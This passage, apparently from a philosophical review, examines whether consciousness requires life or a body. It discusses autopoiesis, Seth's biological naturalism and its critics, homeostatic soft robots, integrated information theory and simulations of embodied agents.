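Enactivists usually explain life with the concept of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced. An autopoietic system continually makes its own parts and maintains its own boundary. In a cell, the membrane keeps the right chemicals together, and their reactions produce more membrane. Ezequiel Di Paolo and others add that living systems are *precarious*, meaning that each of these processes would run down without the others. A robot's steel leg is neither autopoietic nor precarious, because it doesn't make its own material and lasts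 just as well when the robot is switched off.

One can turn this into an argument about consciousness:

1. To have experiences, a system must be something for which things can go well or badly.
2. Things can go well or badly for a system only if its own activity keeps it in existence.
3. This is true only of precarious systems that produce themselves.
4. Only such systems can therefore have experiences.

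The first premise is plausible for pain and hunger but less obvious for seeing a patch of grey. The second is also questionable, because people can care a great deal about things that don't affect their survival. Even if both are true, the conclusion gives only a necessary condition. Bacteria also produce themselves, and it is far from clear that they feel anything.

A simulation can reproduce the pattern of self-production. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model in which particles on a grid form a membrane around a catalyst and repair it when it breaks. If the simulated catalyst disappears, the membrane eventually decays, but nothing in the computer decays with it, since the memory can store a broken membrane as safely as a whole one. The computer needs electricity and repairs, but the simulated cell does nothing to obtain them.

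An enactivist can therefore say that simulated metabolism only represents a precarious system. A functionalist can answer that, within the simulation, each process depends on the others just as it does in a cell. The argument above doesn't settle this disagreement, because it includes no reason why the risk has to be physical. If real risk were what mattered, an engineer could create it without simulating any chemistry. For example, a robot's program might have to find electricity to keep its own computer running. The program's survival would then depend on what it did, although the robot still wouldn't produce its own parts.

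### Rupert's criticism

In *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology*, Rupert criticises the attempt to explain consciousness in terms of life. Enactivists say that living things create "significance" by making sense of their surroundings, but Rupert points out that they define significance as interaction that helps an organism stay alive. It is then true by definition that living things create it, and we learn nothing about what they feel.

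Rupert's main objection concerns the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes feel like anything. Many people who take this problem seriously think that facts about neurons can't solve it, because they describe only what neurons do and how they affect one another. Rupert replies that facts about metabolism and cell division also describe only causes and effects, so anyone who finds facts about neurons insufficient should find facts about the whole organism insufficient too. The problem remains even if consciousness emerges gradually as organisms become more complex, because the added complexity consists only of more relations among parts.

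This seems right as a criticism of enactivists who promise to solve the hard problem. It doesn't show that consciousness can exist without life, because life could be necessary for consciousness without explaining it. It applies equally to computational theories. Rupert suspects that the intuitions behind the hard problem are mistaken, and he doesn't think that experience is beyond science.

In an earlier paper, *Embodiment, Consciousness, and the Massively Representational Mind* (2011), Rupert offers a different explanation of how bodies affect thought. When two points press on someone's arm close together, they feel like one. People can distinguish points that are closer together if they can see the arm, even when they can't see the points, and they do better still when they see the arm through a magnifying glass. Rupert thinks seeing the arm activates additional representations of it in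 the brain, which help the ones activated by touch. If many effects of the body work like this, a simulated arm that activated the same representations would have the same effects.

### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. Like Stapleton, he argues that a brain's function can't be cleanly separated from its material. For example, he cites a study by Chintaluri and Vogels which suggests that neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen. In those cases, the same firing both sends a signal and helps the cell survive.

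His positive argument begins with *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its errors. Some of these predictions are about the inside of the body, and Seth thinks they serve mainly to control it. For example, a predicted body temperature can serve as a target toward which the body adjusts its actual temperature. He suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well this regulation is going. Each neuron also has to regulate itself to stay alive.

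To connect these levels, Seth uses the *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. The free energy of an organism can be written as

$$F = -\ln p(s) + D.$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of the organism's sensory signals $s$ under its model of the world, and $D$, which is never negative, measures how far its current guess about their causes is from the best possible guess. The organism can reduce $F$ by improving its guess, which lowers $D$, or by acting so that it receives more probable signals. For example, someone whose skin feels unexpectedly cold can conclude that a window is open or put on a coat. Living things have to stay within a small range of states to survive, so Seth sees reducing free energy as common to perception and metabolism. He suggests that it may be physically the same process in both, but acknowledges that this is disputed.

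The formula alone can't show that consciousness requires life, since a program can also calculate $F$ and reduce it. Seth answers that in organisms, reducing $F$ is a continuous physical process, and that algorithms are only "pale shadows" of it. But then his argument depends on the living material, and the principle doesn't explain why that material should matter to experience.

Seth thinks the body matters for some reason other than the computations it performs. He mentions a variant in which consciousness is a computation that only living things can carry out, but he finds it less appealing. A simulated metabolism would be guaranteed to produce consciousness only if computation is enough for consciousness, which he doubts. He expects a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily carbon-based. He adds that his case isn't conclusive.

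Passive dynamics matter little on this view. A steel spring isn't alive, and the living cells of a springy muscle keep themselves alive whether or not the muscle makes walking easier. Seth leaves open whether a living system could be conscious without a body in the usual sense. He considers the brain organoid, a small cluster of human brain cells grown in a laboratory, which typically has no body to control.

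### Replies to Seth

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks that predictive processing is the wrong basis for it. A male funnel-web spider spends nearly all his life in a den. Staying there would minimize surprises, but he has to leave to mate. Seth had answered a similar objection by saying that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping things the same, and that the spider's internal state is perfectly stable in the den.

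His other example is a coral that releases its eggs and sperm into the sea. If it does this at the same time as its neighbours, it may have offspring, but it will never sense them, so good timing can't make its future sensations more predictable. Godfrey-Smith concludes that prediction serves action, and not the other way round. This is a strong objection to treating the reduction of surprise as the purpose of everything organisms do. It is a weaker objection to a theory of perception in animals, which he thinks may well be correct. But without the wider principle, Seth loses his main link between what cells do and what people feel.

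In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner points out that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them without being alive, they would give no reason to think that consciousness requires life. A supporter of Seth could answer that only their combination is unique to life, but would then have to explain why consciousness needs the whole combination.

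In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two forms of biological naturalism. The first presumably holds that a system's material matters because of what it enables the system to do, and the second that it matters in itself. Schwitzgebel objects to the second by imagining two systems that learn, use sophisticated language, cooperate and pursue long-term goals equally well, although only one is conscious. Anyone who thinks their materials could explain this difference has to deny that consciousness plays an important psychological role, or the view collapses into the first form. The objection is awkward for Seth if he holds that living material matters in itself. He says that he doesn't need to choose between the two views, because a property that seems intrinsic at one level may turn out to be a pattern of activity at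 a finer one. If it does, though, a sufficiently detailed simulation could reproduce the pattern, and he would need another reason to deny that the simulation is conscious.

*Diverse Intelligence*, another reply, argues that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious. It cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and unexpected abilities in very simple systems. These cases make it harder to say what counts as alive, but they are weaker evidence about consciousness, because a surprising ability doesn't show that a system feels anything.

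### Robots that look after themselves

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose robots whose main goal would be to preserve themselves. *Homeostasis* is the regulation of a body's internal state, such as its temperature, within limits that allow survival. Engineers usually try to make robots tough, but Man and Damasio suggest making them vulnerable on purpose. A robot could have a soft body with sensors throughout to detect stretching, pressure or damage. It would learn how these internal signals relate to what it sees and hears, and would evaluate its actions by their effects on its own condition. They think such a machine might have something equivalent to feelings, and that researchers could use it to investigate consciousness.

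This soft body, unlike the soft bag of the coffee-balloon gripper, adds to the controller's work, because the controller has to monitor and protect something easily damaged. The body matters as a source of goals and values, and any computation it saves is incidental.

It isn't obvious that Man and Damasio's proposal requires a physical robot. A program can already keep simulated variables, such as an energy level, within set limits, and simulated sensors can detect damage to simulated skin. Man and Damasio could object that nothing is really at stake for such a program. But often little is at stake for a robot's program either, since an engineer can copy it into a new body when the old one breaks. An enactivist would object to both, because even a robot that regulates its temperature and battery doesn't produce its own parts. Seth also allows that robots could have real homeostasis without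 this self-production, or autopoiesis. The proposal is therefore most attractive to someone who thinks that feelings come from regulating a vulnerable body, and it is hard to see why that person should reject a sufficiently rich simulation.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed *integrated information theory*, which identifies each conscious experience with the causal structure of a physical system, or how the system's parts constrain one another's past and future states. The system must be integrated, so that dividing it into separate parts would lose some of this structure. The theory gives no special role to life or computation.

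A simplified measure illustrates the idea. Take two units, each of which is on or off at random. Let $X$ be their joint state now and $X'$ their joint state one step later, and define

$$\Phi = I(X;X') - I(X_1;X_1') - I(X_2;X_2').$$

The first term is the information, in bits, that the pair's present state gives about its next state. The other terms are the information that each unit's present state gives about its own next state. If each unit copies the other, the pair's present state determines its next state, so the first term is 2 bits. Neither unit's state predicts its own next state, so the other terms are 0 and $\Phi$ is 2. If each unit copies itself, the first term is still 2 bits, but the other terms are 1 bit each, so $\Phi$ is 0. The theory's own measure is much more elaborate. It depends on what would happen if someone set the units to each possible state, and it compares different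 ways of dividing the system.

A computer could simulate the first pair by storing two numbers and having a processor swap them. The numbers would change correctly, but they wouldn't act on each other directly as the units do. According to the theory, the computer's own physical connections determine whether it is conscious and what it experiences, so it doesn't gain a system's consciousness or experiences by simulating that system. Seth notes that, on this theory, a network in which signals only move forwards would have no consciousness, whereas one with the right physical loops would have some, whatever it was made of.

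Simulated metabolism therefore wouldn't help make a system conscious, but real metabolism has no special value either. A real leg would count only if it belonged to the most integrated part of the agent, which seems unlikely because connections within the brain are far denser than those between brain and leg. The theory is very controversial, but someone who rejects it can still accept that its measures capture something about how a system is organised.

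### Offloading and integration in a simulated agent

Langer and Ay (2021), in *How Morphological Computation Shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, measured morphological computation and integrated information in the same very simple simulated agent. The agent had two sensors, a small controller and two motors, and it had to move around a track while avoiding the walls. They changed its body by making the sensors longer or shorter. For each body, they calculated a controller that made success as likely as possible, much as Rückert and Neumann did for their pendulum.

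Their measure of morphological computation was close to the one Ay had developed with Zahedi. They measured integrated information by calculating how much worse a model of the controller would become if its parts could no longer influence one another from one step to the next.

The controller tended to need less integration when the body and its surroundings contributed more. This makes sense because a controller has less need to combine information from different sources if the body already makes most mistakes unlikely.

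Offloading could therefore affect consciousness indirectly, by changing what kind of controller an agent needs. If integrated information theory is right, the effect could be the opposite of what supporters of embodiment would expect, since an agent with a very helpful body could manage with a less conscious controller. But Langer and Ay's agent had only one simple task, whereas an animal that doesn't have to think about its legs may use the spare capacity for something that requires more integration.

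The relation may also differ while an agent is still learning. In a later study, *Outsourcing Control Requires Control Complexity*, Langer and Ay found that agents had to learn how their surroundings behaved before they could interact well with them. A more complex controller could help with this. Offloading might therefore require a good deal of integration at first, even if the agent could later manage with less.

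Neither study can show how conscious an agent would be. Langer and Ay's measure of integration is much simpler than the one the theory uses, and it describes the controller's abstract design, while the theory concerns physical causes. The processor that ran their simulation had the same wiring whether the sensors were long or short. To test the indirect route as the theory requires, researchers would have to build the different controllers as physical circuits. Simulated bodies would be enough for that experiment, because a circuit that receives the same signals from a simulated body as from a real one can have the same design.
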